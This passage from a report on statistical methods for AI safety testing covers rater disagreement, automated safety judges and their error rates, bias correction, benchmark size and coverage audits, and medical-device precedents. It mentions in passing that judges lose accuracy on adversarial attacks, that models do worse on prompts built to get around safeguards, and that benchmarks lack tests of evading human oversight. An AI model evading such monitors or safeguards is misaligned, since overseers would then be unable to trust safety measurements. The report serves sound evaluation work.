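Part of this disagreement seems to come from an unclear rule. If a rubric stated whether an explicit reminder is necessary, the two psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a response contains one, though they might still disagree about whether it should. The study's evidence for three coherent philosophies is also weaker than it appears. Its methods section describes 5 as the best mark on every factor, but its results section describes the third psychiatrist's high marks for harm as a sign of greater concern. If 5 is the best mark, this psychiatrist was the strictest about tone and limits and the least worried about harm.

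Jafari and colleagues also report that raters disagreed most on the most dangerous topics. Marks differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations, and 0.46 points for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The gap is probably real but small on a five-point scale.

Testers could find out whether raters disagree because of error or different standards by having each rater rescore some of the responses a few weeks later. If raters differ from each other no more than they differ from their own earlier scores, the disagreement is mostly error. If each rater is consistent over time but they still differ from each other, they have different standards. Neither HealthBench nor the psychiatrists' study included this kind of rescoring. A regulator could reasonably require it, since rescoring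 100 responses would cost little.

### What each view means for a pass mark

If disagreement among raters is error, a system has one true harm rate and the regulator can set one limit. The developer has to write the scoring rule before the test, train the raters and take a majority vote. It also has to report the raters' sensitivity and specificity, measured against a careful expert decision on a sample of responses. A pass then means that the system rarely breaks the written rule. But designers may choose a rule because raters can apply it consistently, as with AILuminate's check for a disclaimer on medical advice, and forget the harm it was supposed to measure.

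If raters disagree because they apply different standards, the system has a different harm rate under each standard. The regulator must then decide whose standard counts, which is a policy choice that can't be made from an agreement coefficient. It could apply the limit to each rater or group of raters separately and require the system to pass under the strictest. This protects people whose concerns a majority would outvote, but lets one unusually severe rater block a product.

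A compromise is to define a harmful response as one that a substantial minority of qualified people would call harmful. Suppose the regulator sets that minority at 20% and wants to show that fewer than 1% of responses are harmful by this definition. If 14 clinicians rated every response, the regulator would need 312 responses without a single flag, or 4,368 ratings. It would need fewer ratings if each response went to one clinician, chosen at random from a large pool, and only flagged responses went to a bigger panel, which would decide whether the objection is widely shared. This method needs about 1,500 responses with no confirmed objection, so about 1,500 ratings plus the panel's. The pool must be large because if the same lenient clinician read all 1,500 responses, the panel might never see the harmful ones.

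## How reliable automated judges are

Human scoring is slow. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI judges in health care, describes one project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements against patients' records. In another, doctors took about ten minutes to grade each AI-written summary of patient records, while an AI judge took 22 seconds. At ten minutes each, 10,000 chatbot responses would keep one doctor busy for most of a working year. Testers who run thousands of scenarios therefore usually leave the scoring to an AI judge, and the judge's mistakes affect the harm rate they report.

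### Nine real harms in 109 flags

Testers can assess an automated judge the way doctors assess a screening test, by measuring its sensitivity and specificity against a reference standard, usually the consensus of several careful raters.

Suppose a chatbot with a true harm rate of 0.1% gives 10,000 responses, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). On average, the results are as follows.

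| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Cleared | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Counting the judge's flags gives a harm rate of 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate of 0.1%, and only about one flag in 12 is correct. The judge still gets 99% of its verdicts right, but a judge that cleared every response would get 99.9% right.

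As with a single human rater, false alarms make up most of the reported rate. That rate would be 1.00% for a chatbot that never did harm and 1.18% for one that did harm twice as often as this one.

Some judges err mostly the other way, missing violations more often than they flag acceptable responses. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, compared several judges with human labels and found three that did this. For one of them, Fanar, missed violations outnumbered false alarms by about 14 to one under one set of instructions and 20 to one under another, but by only five to one when the instructions included examples. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven specialised safety judges on Chinese chatbot responses to disguised harmful requests. No judge both caught the largest share of harmful responses and raised the fewest false alarms.

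### Correcting the harm rate

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can work back from the flags to the harm rate. Let h be the true harm rate, f the share of responses flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flags consist of harmful responses that the judge catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake, so

f = Se × h + (1 − Sp) × (1 − h).

Solving for h gives

h = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

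Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges. In the example, it gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.1%, the true rate.

In practice, the tester has to estimate Se and Sp from a validation sample, a set of responses that both raters and the judge have scored. If this sample contains m harmful and r harmless responses, and the judge scores n responses in the test, the variance of the corrected rate is about

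[f(1 − f)/n + h² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − h)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

When harm is rare, h² is tiny, so the sensitivity term almost vanishes and nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from the specificity term. For the 10,000 responses in the example, the formula gives these approximate results.

| Harmless responses in the validation sample | Standard error of the corrected rate (points) | Upper confidence bound |
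|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.94% |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.71% |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.42% |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.37% |
| Specificity known exactly | 0.12 | 0.29% |

To bring the bound below 0.5%, raters would have to score about 2,700 harmless responses. Without the judge, they could reach the same bound by reading about 950 responses from the test, if only one was harmful.

Lee and colleagues derive when using human ratings to correct a judge is better than using the same number of ratings to score the test directly. For correction to be better with this judge, the harm rate would have to be above about 1.4%, even if the judge scored an unlimited number of responses. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.93%. When they checked seven judges against users' preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, none was accurate enough to beat human scoring alone, although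 GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on a second benchmark.

Medical surveys have the same problem. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) corrected an East African survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants had tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true rate could have been close to zero or nearly 10%. Most of this uncertainty arose because the test's specificity was estimated in a study that included only 32 people without HIV.

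The correction can also produce a misleading zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used a judge that had wrongly flagged three of 94 validation items, or 3.2%. Any flag rate below 3.2% therefore became zero after correction. But with only 94 items, the judge's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. In a safety report, such a zero would look like a clean result even if the judge had flagged hundreds of responses.

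### Letting raters check the flags

A judge is more useful as a filter. In the example, raters would read the 109 flagged responses, discard the 100 false alarms and confirm nine harms. Nine harms in 10,000 responses give an upper bound of 0.16% on the harm rate, and dividing by the judge's sensitivity raises it to 0.17%. Raters who read all 10,000 responses and found all ten harms would get the same bound. This saving depends on the judge actually catching 90% of harmful responses.

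Missed harms are most dangerous when a test produces no confirmed flags. If a system's harm rate is h, each response produces a confirmed flag with probability Se × h, so the probability of no confirmed flags in n scenarios is (1 − Se × h)ⁿ. The table shows how this affects the 299-scenario test for a 1% limit.

| Sensitivity | Chance that a system with a 1% harm rate passes 299 scenarios | Clean scenarios needed to bring the chance below 5% |
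|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 299 |
| 90% | 7% | 332 |
| 80% | 9% | 373 |
| 50% | 22% | 598 |

The regulator must also allow for uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity. If the judge caught 45 of 50 known harmful responses, its true sensitivity could be as low as 78%. If the regulator splits the 5% risk of false certification equally between this uncertainty and the test itself, it would need 470 clean scenarios. If the judge caught 180 of 200, the regulator would need 433. Fifty to 100 known harmful responses are therefore usually enough for this purpose, since a few dozen extra scenarios take less work than finding another 100 harmful responses.

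Even 50 harmful responses can be hard to find, because at a harm rate of 0.1%, raters would have to read about 50,000 random responses. Testers can collect harmful responses from older models or deliberate attacks instead, but a judge may recognise these more easily than the failures of the chatbot under test. Raters can also look for missed harms by reading a random sample of the responses that the judge cleared. If they read 1,000 and find no harm, missed harms could still make up 0.3% of responses. This check needs about as many ratings as testing without a judge, so most of the reduction in ratings from using a judge comes from trusting its measured sensitivity.

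For the Chinese benchmark, Yang and colleagues focused human checking on doubtful cases. Three AI models labelled each response, and experts then checked 20% of the cases where all three agreed, 40% where they split two to one and 80% where all three gave different labels. Checking unanimous cases is essential because models with the same blind spot will give the same wrong label.

Testers should measure the sensitivity of the whole scoring process, including the software around the judge. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. When a check flags nothing, no correction can recover the harm rate. The judge had described many such problems, noting a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But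 its scoring form had no suitable category for most of them, and the final pass/fail check ignored its scores anyway.

### Rewording the rules

An automated judge's verdicts may depend on how its written rules are worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this with 500 records of AI agents at work, 300 from the benchmark ASSEBench and 200 from another, R-Judge. Each ASSEBench record has a strict and a lenient human label. Weng and colleagues chose 150 clear records, on which the two labels agree, and 150 ambiguous ones, on which the labels differ.

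Weng and colleagues rewrote a safety policy in three ways that preserved its meaning: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, and moving the exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt is identical, so the researchers ran the original policy three times to measure this background rate and subtracted it from their results. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one to see whether the judges responded to a real change in the rules.

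| Judge | Records | Verdicts changed on an identical rerun | Extra changes, all three rewrites | Extra changes, moved exceptions | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
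| GPT-5.6-sol | 200 | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The first four are small models that companies sell for high-volume work, and the last is a much larger one. The last column comes from a separate set of 200 ASSEBench records for each judge. The largest effect of a single rewrite was 10.4%, when a change of sentence structure altered Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts. For the two GPT models, chance could explain the average effect of the rewrites.

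Switching from strict to lenient rules had a far larger effect, and almost every changed verdict went from unsafe to safe, as it should. A regulator therefore has to specify exactly how strict the rules are, as well as the limit.

In tests by Weng and colleagues, rewriting clear records without changing their meaning changed an extra 2.7% to 6.5% of the small judges' verdicts. This is better evidence than the figure they emphasise, which is that 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear records under such rewrites. Half of the ASSEBench records were clear, and three of the five rewrites in the main experiment preserved the meaning, so random changes would have put about 30% in this group. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in a harm rate, but when the rate is near a limit of 1%, even a small shift in one direction could decide the result.

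The effects also depended on the policy. When Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least affected small judge to the most affected. A validation result therefore applies only to the judge and policy tested.

Judges sometimes return no usable verdict. Gemini 3 Flash gave unreadable output for 153 of the rewritten prompts. In *UDHRBench*, one judge's safety filter stopped it from scoring some responses, disproportionately the harmful ones. A tester who drops such cases will report too low a harm rate.

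### Five sets of prompts, five scorers

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as harmful. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave 13 open models the prompts from five harm benchmarks, whose categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They then scored every response with all five benchmarks' scorers, each made up of a judge model and its instructions, scale and pass mark. Each model answered each prompt only once, so differences between scorers can't come from randomness in the responses.

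The prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, gave these results.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Responses scored unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance with a request that breaks the policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

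Much of this spread probably reflects different definitions of harm rather than mistakes. The experiment had no human labels, so it can't show which scorer is most accurate under its own definition. Because the scorers' results differ this much, a limit on the harm rate means little unless the regulator also names the scorer.

Across all the benchmarks, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rates more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. But scorers had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the comparison as suggestive.

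The model rankings were stable at the top and bottom across all scorers except ForbiddenQuestions, which was excluded because it rated almost everything unsafe. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models that developers had altered to stop refusing requests were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. Depending on the scorer, one model trained for finance moved across nine positions, and a medical model and a second finance model each moved across six.

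Agreement also varied by type of harm. The average correlation between benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. A regulator could reasonably use one well-validated scorer to compare models on fraud, but would need several, or human raters, for privacy.

### A judge of suicide risk

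VERA-MH, a benchmark from the mental-health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Its first automated judge was far too lenient. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that the judge rated the chatbot's behaviour "Best Practice" 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians, and never rated it "Actively Damaging", which clinicians did 7% of the time.

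The company then revised the benchmark. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version against six clinicians. AI models played ten fictional users in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians independently rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and directed the user to human help. The worst rating was now "High Potential for Harm".

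Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians. When Bentley and colleagues treated the main judge, GPT-4o, as one more rater, alpha was 0.76, so the judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Alpha between the judge and the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81, but this higher figure doesn't mean that the judge was better than a clinician, because a majority of three is steadier than any one of them.

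The judges were weaker at catching serious failures. Bentley and colleagues tested four judge models, which caught between 77.4% and 84.9% of the cases that the clinicians' majority had given the worst rating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed most with the clinicians (alpha 0.82) but caught the fewest of these cases, while GPT-5.2 caught the most with an alpha of 0.78. A tester who chose by alpha alone would therefore have picked the judge that missed the most of these cases.

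False alarms were common too. When an individual clinician had given one of the two better ratings, GPT-4o gave the worst rating about 6% of the time. With that error rate, its ratings couldn't show that a chatbot is below a 3% limit unless clinicians checked the responses GPT-4o flagged.

Each of the four judges gave very similar ratings when it scored the same conversations five times, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98. Repeating the scoring would therefore do little to remove a judge's errors, because it mostly repeats them.

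The study is a good model for validating a judge, but it is small and not independent. Spring Health developed the benchmark, paid for the study and employed all six clinicians. The ten fictional users were all adults. Clinicians' ratings of how openly these users talked about their distress matched the designers' instructions only 36.5% of the time. The benchmark may therefore include too little testing with users who hide their distress, who are the hardest to assess.

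### Replacing raters, and replacing the judge

Automated judges do best on questions with a clear answer. Genovese and colleagues describe a study by Diekmann and colleagues in which five judges and three experts rated 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The judges matched the experts' median rating 98% of the time on whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, 70% on how much harm it could do and 49% on empathy. The 98% figure is high partly because serious errors were rare. Genovese and colleagues conclude that judges should support clinicians rather than replace them.

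For an acceptance decision, an automated judge can reasonably read every response first if the tester has measured its sensitivity on similar responses and raters check the responses it flags. It can replace raters completely only if its false-alarm rate is far below the limit.

AILuminate's grades rely on the assumption that a judge's errors mostly cancel out when two systems are compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption on exam questions using Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers by the model Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. In one comparison, using a single model's error rates for both models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

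Safety judges show similar differences. In the suicide study, GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 for its own conversations and 0.71 for Gemini 3's. Bentley and colleagues advise against letting a model judge itself, although the other judges showed a similar pattern. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy fell towards chance on responses to adversarial attacks. The validation sample therefore has to include each tested system's responses to the kinds of prompts used in the test.

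Replacing the judge model also requires a new validation, but much of it takes little work because the tester can run the new judge on the stored validation sample, which raters have already scored. The tester should compare the two judges' sensitivity and specificity separately for each type of harm, and count missing verdicts. A similar overall flag rate is not enough, because a new judge that misses ten more harms and raises ten more false alarms than the old one will have the same rate. In the suicide study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the clinicians almost equally well, at 0.78 and 0.77, but agreed with each other less, at 0.73.

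If the regulator wants to compare new results with old ones, the new judge must rescore the old responses. Otherwise an apparent improvement in the chatbot could come entirely from the change of judge.

A stored sample goes out of date as newer chatbots refuse and hedge in different ways. Khan and Hadfield-Menell see the ForbiddenQuestions scorer as a warning, since it can no longer distinguish between current models. Raters should therefore score some fresh responses at every validation, even if the judge hasn't changed. Developers should also record the judge's exact version, since a provider may update a model without changing its name.

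## What audits of published benchmarks find

Most published safety benchmarks are too small to show that an update has halved the rate of a rare harm, and many leave whole types of harm untested. Researchers found this by calculating how small a change benchmarks of these sizes can detect and by reading hundreds of the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

### What eight test suites could detect

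Kaur estimated how often eight widely used test suites, of 250 to 2,100 items each, would detect an update that cut the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. She simulated 8,000 such comparisons for each suite. The table shows the smallest suite, the largest and the two most widely cited.

| Suite | What it tests | Items | Power to detect the halving | Upper confidence bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
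|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Needless refusals | 250 | 14.9% | 1.2% | 78% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 400 | 18.7% | 0.75% | 67% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | 22.6% | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | Knowledge of safety | 2,100 | 59.3% | 0.14% | 12% |

None of the eight suites reaches the usual standard of 80% power. If both model versions answered the same items and the update added no new failures, the largest suite's power would rise to about 98%, but suites of 520 items or fewer would still be far too small.

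When a model gives no harmful responses, seven of the eight suites have enough items (at least 299) to show that its harm rate is below 1%. None has the 2,995 needed to show that it is below 0.1%.

Kaur had to assume the harm rates because developers publish few of them. If she had assumed a starting rate of 8% instead of 1%, she would have found that half of the suites had enough power. Her figures depend only on the number of items, so they aren't a ranking of the suites by quality.

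The suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests, so a perfect score shows that a chatbot doesn't refuse them. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Its designers made the 2,100-item subset by removing questions with highly sensitive keywords, which commercial chatbots' filters might have blocked. The tightest bound in the table therefore comes from a knowledge test without its most sensitive questions. Kaur acknowledges these differences but compares the suites because people cite all of them as evidence that a model is safe to release.

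A regulator can calculate a bound only if the developer reports how many responses it tested and how many were harmful. In a preliminary review of nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, Kaur found just one harm rate reported with both numbers.

Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 0.24% and 1.2% of the responses were harmful.

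### How designers build benchmarks

Two larger reviews examined design as well as size. Yu and colleagues searched machine-learning, language-technology and AI-ethics conferences, along with a preprint server, for papers on safety benchmarks. They coded the benchmarks in batches, recording which risks each one covered, how it measured them and how it connected its scores to real harm. After 160 benchmarks they stopped finding new practices, and they continued to 210 to make sure. This is a good way to find out which practices exist, but it does not produce a random sample, so the percentages are only a rough guide, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge by calling them indicative.

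The second review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers language-model benchmarks of all kinds. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model then cut them to 522. From those, 29 experts selected 445 benchmarks and recorded what each claimed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what evidence supported its claims. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, the category that includes harmlessness. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their average kappa was 0.52, so these percentages are approximate too.

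Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer.

A confidence interval describes a wider population of scenarios only if the benchmark's scenarios are a random sample of it, so calculating one would not always have helped. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling, and 7.0% used only random sampling. About 39% relied at least partly on data that was easy to obtain. A regulator who applies sample-size formulas to such a benchmark is assuming that models fail as often on the convenient scenarios as on typical ones.

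Most safety benchmarks also treat all harms as equal. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Under pass/fail scoring, a chatbot that insults ten users scores the same as one that gives ten users instructions for making a poison.

Coverage was also narrow. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of the 210 benchmarks as testing known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests. Another 33 tested for new forms of known risks, and seven tested for risks that testers usually overlook or had not foreseen. About two-thirds of the benchmarks tested only single exchanges, and only about a third documented their blind spots. In the broader review, 53.4% of papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

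### Large totals and empty categories

*Bench-2-CoP* shows that a large number of questions does not guarantee broad coverage. The researchers used the public documentation of five major AI developers to identify the benchmarks those companies used. After excluding tests of coding and mathematics, the researchers chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. An AI model assigned the questions to 22 categories of capability and behaviour from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On 597 questions that experts had also labelled, the model's agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for behaviours.

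The table gives the number of questions in some of these categories. The last column shows the upper confidence bound if every question were an independent safety scenario and the system never failed.

| Category | Questions | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 194,955 | 0.0015% |
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 0.003% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 9% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 16% |
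| Autonomy | 5 | 45% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | None |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | None |
| Automated AI research | 0 | None |

Two more categories, collusion and conflict between AI systems, were empty. The total is so large mainly because MMLU, a collection of exam questions, supplied 115,700 items. The AI model classified most of these as tests of hallucination, since a wrong answer to a factual question is false information. The official MMLU test has only about 14,000 questions, so the figure also appears to include about 100,000 training questions.

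Combining categories can make gaps in coverage harder to see. *Bench-2-CoP* groups categories into four broad risks and counts 3,396 questions under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Only 17 of these test the relevant capabilities, and most of the others concern harmful or unlawful behaviour in general. Loss of control has 844 questions, but 813 of them concern misalignment with human values, and most of those are about ethical theories from philosophy exams.

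The empty categories support the conclusion that developers can't demonstrate compliance using the benchmarks they cite most often. They don't prove that nobody tests for these dangers, because four of the six benchmarks measure general knowledge or reasoning, and the researchers deliberately left out specialised and confidential evaluations.

### Requiring a bound in every category

A limit on a chatbot's overall harm rate can miss a high rate in one category. Suppose a benchmark has 12 categories with 1,000 scenarios each, and a chatbot gives harmful responses to 10% of the scenarios about suicide but to none of the others. With 100 failures in 12,000 scenarios, the upper confidence bound on its overall harm rate is about 0.98%, so it would pass a limit of 1%. A regulator can avoid this problem by applying its limit to each category separately.

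To show that its harm rate is below 1% in every category, the chatbot would need 299 clean scenarios in each, or 3,588 in total. Using 12 tests doesn't require the regulator to make each one stricter. If the harm rate is above 1% in any category, the chatbot has less than a 5% chance of passing that category's test, and therefore of passing all 12.

If the regulator publishes the 12 bounds and wants to be 95% confident that all of them are correct, it has to divide the 5% risk of error among the categories. Each category then needs 546 clean scenarios, for a total of 6,552.

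The main difficulty is that good systems will often fail. A chatbot with a harm rate of 0.1% in every category has a 74% chance of getting through 299 scenarios in one category without a failure, but only a 3% chance of doing so in all 12. If the regulator uses 773 scenarios per category and allows up to three failures in each, the chance of passing all 12 rises to about 91%, with 9,276 scenarios in total. A limit of 0.1% would take 35,940 scenarios even with no failures allowed, so a regulator should probably keep such strict limits for the few categories where the harm is worst.

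### Two large benchmarks by category

The Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB) is large overall but has relatively few questions for each department or metric. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,069 open-ended clinical questions, mostly in Chinese, which 32 specialists developed and revised. The questions cover 26 hospital departments and 30 metrics, such as recognising an emergency or avoiding a lethal combination of drugs, with an average of about 80 questions per department and 69 per metric. Oncology has 70, so if a model failed none of them, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate in oncology would be about 4%.

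There were also few specialists per department. Oncology had four, and dentistry, imaging, and thyroid and breast surgery had two each. In each of the other 22 departments, one doctor set the standard for a good answer.

CSEDB reports a weighted average score, not a harm rate. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 and weights it from 1 to 5 for clinical importance. Avoiding a lethal drug interaction has a weight of 5, and planning follow-up care has a weight of 2. A model that misses one lethal interaction but writes three perfect follow-up plans therefore scores 6 out of 11. An average like this can help developers find weaknesses, but it can't show that dangerous errors are rare. It is also unclear how many of the 17 safety metrics are pass/fail, since the paper gives the number as eight in its text but shows 15 in its table.

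Wang and colleagues tested six models, which averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness. MedGPT, a medical model made by Medlinker, scored highest. Medlinker is the first affiliation listed on the paper and hosts the study's data, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

The scoring is also too uncertain for a fixed pass mark. DeepSeek-R1 judged the answers even though it was one of the models tested. Three other judges ranked the models almost identically, but their scores differed from DeepSeek-R1's by an average of 0.23 to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. Wang and colleagues call these differences small. The differences may partly cancel in an average, but a quarter of the scale is a lot for a single answer. Four oncologists who scored the same material had a kappa of only 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement.

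In the repeated runs, each model answered 60 of the questions ten times, and the researchers averaged the worst score for each question. By this measure, MedGPT's score was about a third lower than for a single answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell below 0.1. These figures deserve more weight than the paper's averages because a patient who gets the worst answer isn't helped by the other nine. However, they are based on only two questions per metric.

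AILuminate has far more scenarios in each category. LatticeFlow AI's *MLCommons / AILuminate* lists 24,000 prompts, half of them in a practice set. The hidden official set has 1,000 prompts per hazard, more than the 773 in the calculation above. If the prompts were independent and the scoring accurate, AILuminate could test a 1% limit in every category and allow a few failures.

Both conditions are doubtful. If a category's 1,000 prompts came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would give about as much information as 526 independent prompts. Outsiders can't check whether the prompts are related in this way because they are secret. MLCommons could publish the number of families and the correlation within them without revealing any prompts. If the judge that scores responses wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, a perfectly safe system would have a measured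 harm rate ten times what the top grade allows.

MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard and an overall grade, which is more precise. A system that just earns the top overall grade has at most 12 violations in 12,000 responses, so its true violation rate could be just under 0.2%, compared with almost 0.6% for a single hazard. But a system can earn a good overall grade despite doing poorly on one hazard, so a regulator needs both kinds of grade, along with the error bands that Ghosh and colleagues calculated.

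The grades also apply only to the kinds of conversation that MLCommons tests. The current version, 1.1, covers single exchanges, and results are available for English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. MLCommons's draft benchmark for such attacks measures how far a system's performance falls from its normal level.

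### Why developers don't keep benchmarks up to date

Benchmarks also become outdated. MLCommons (2026) warns that a test built for last year's models may distinguish poorly between this year's, even though it still produces scores and grades as usual. Keeping a benchmark useful therefore requires regular maintenance, which few developers do.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that AI companies would soon train their models on any prompt he published, so he gave each dataset an expected expiry date. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

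They gave practical reasons. One had meant to maintain his benchmark, but never learned whether anyone was using it and lost the incentive. Another, who worked on mental health, had trouble getting new data. Getting clinicians to agree on what counted as harm had already taken several rounds of scoring and group training sessions, and it was extremely hard to find times when they could all meet.

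Cost explains some of this, though probably not all. At the illustrative price of $20 per scenario used earlier, replacing all 9,276 scenarios in the 12-category test would cost about $186,000. A large AI company could easily afford that every few months, but a university group would struggle to afford it once, especially if it also had to pay clinicians to score the responses.

The developers had hoped that people would use their benchmarks to measure progress, compare models and hold companies accountable, but most didn't know how the benchmarks were used in practice. One suspected that companies used safety benchmarks for public relations, so they could say that a product was "okay", and another worried that good scores gave model developers a false sense of safety. These are opinions, not documented cases of misuse. The researchers recruited the five interviewees mainly through their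 own contacts, so the interviews can't represent the field and are better evidence of why maintenance stops than of how often it does.

The industry participants didn't rely on published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They used internal tests, attacks by specialist testers, and users' logs and feedback, and they changed these methods constantly. Such tests can keep up with a product much better than a fixed public dataset can, but companies rarely let outsiders examine them. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information on how companies use public benchmarks and pass it to benchmark developers, who would then at least know which benchmarks were worth updating.

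## What medical device studies and clinical trials require

Medical regulators have long used limited tests to decide whether a product is fit to sell. Some products they review are now AI systems, such as programs that check photographs for eye disease, so medical regulation is the closest existing precedent for regulatory testing of AI.

### Sizing a diagnostic study

A company that wants to sell a diagnostic device first defines its *intended use*, which specifies the disease it is meant to detect, the patients it is for, and the equipment it is used with. The company then chooses a *reference standard*, the best available method for determining who has the disease, and a *performance goal*, a threshold set before the study. The device succeeds if the lower confidence bound on its accuracy is above the goal. For a harm rate, the upper confidence bound must be below a preset limit.

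Only patients who have the disease provide information about sensitivity, so they usually determine the size of the study. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give the total number of people as

N = Se(1 − Se) / (SE² × φ),

where Se is the expected sensitivity, SE is the standard error the company is aiming for, and φ is the share of people with the disease. Suppose a company expects a sensitivity of 85% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so SE has to be 0.05/1.96, or 0.0255. The company then needs 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.0255², or about 196 patients with the disease. If one person in ten has it, the study needs about 1,960 people.

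The other 1,764 people give a much more precise estimate of specificity, to within 1.4 points if specificity is 90%. Other measures can require more people. About 49% of this device's positive results would be correct, and estimating that percentage to within 5 points would take about 2,200 people, according to another of Whittle and colleagues' formulas.

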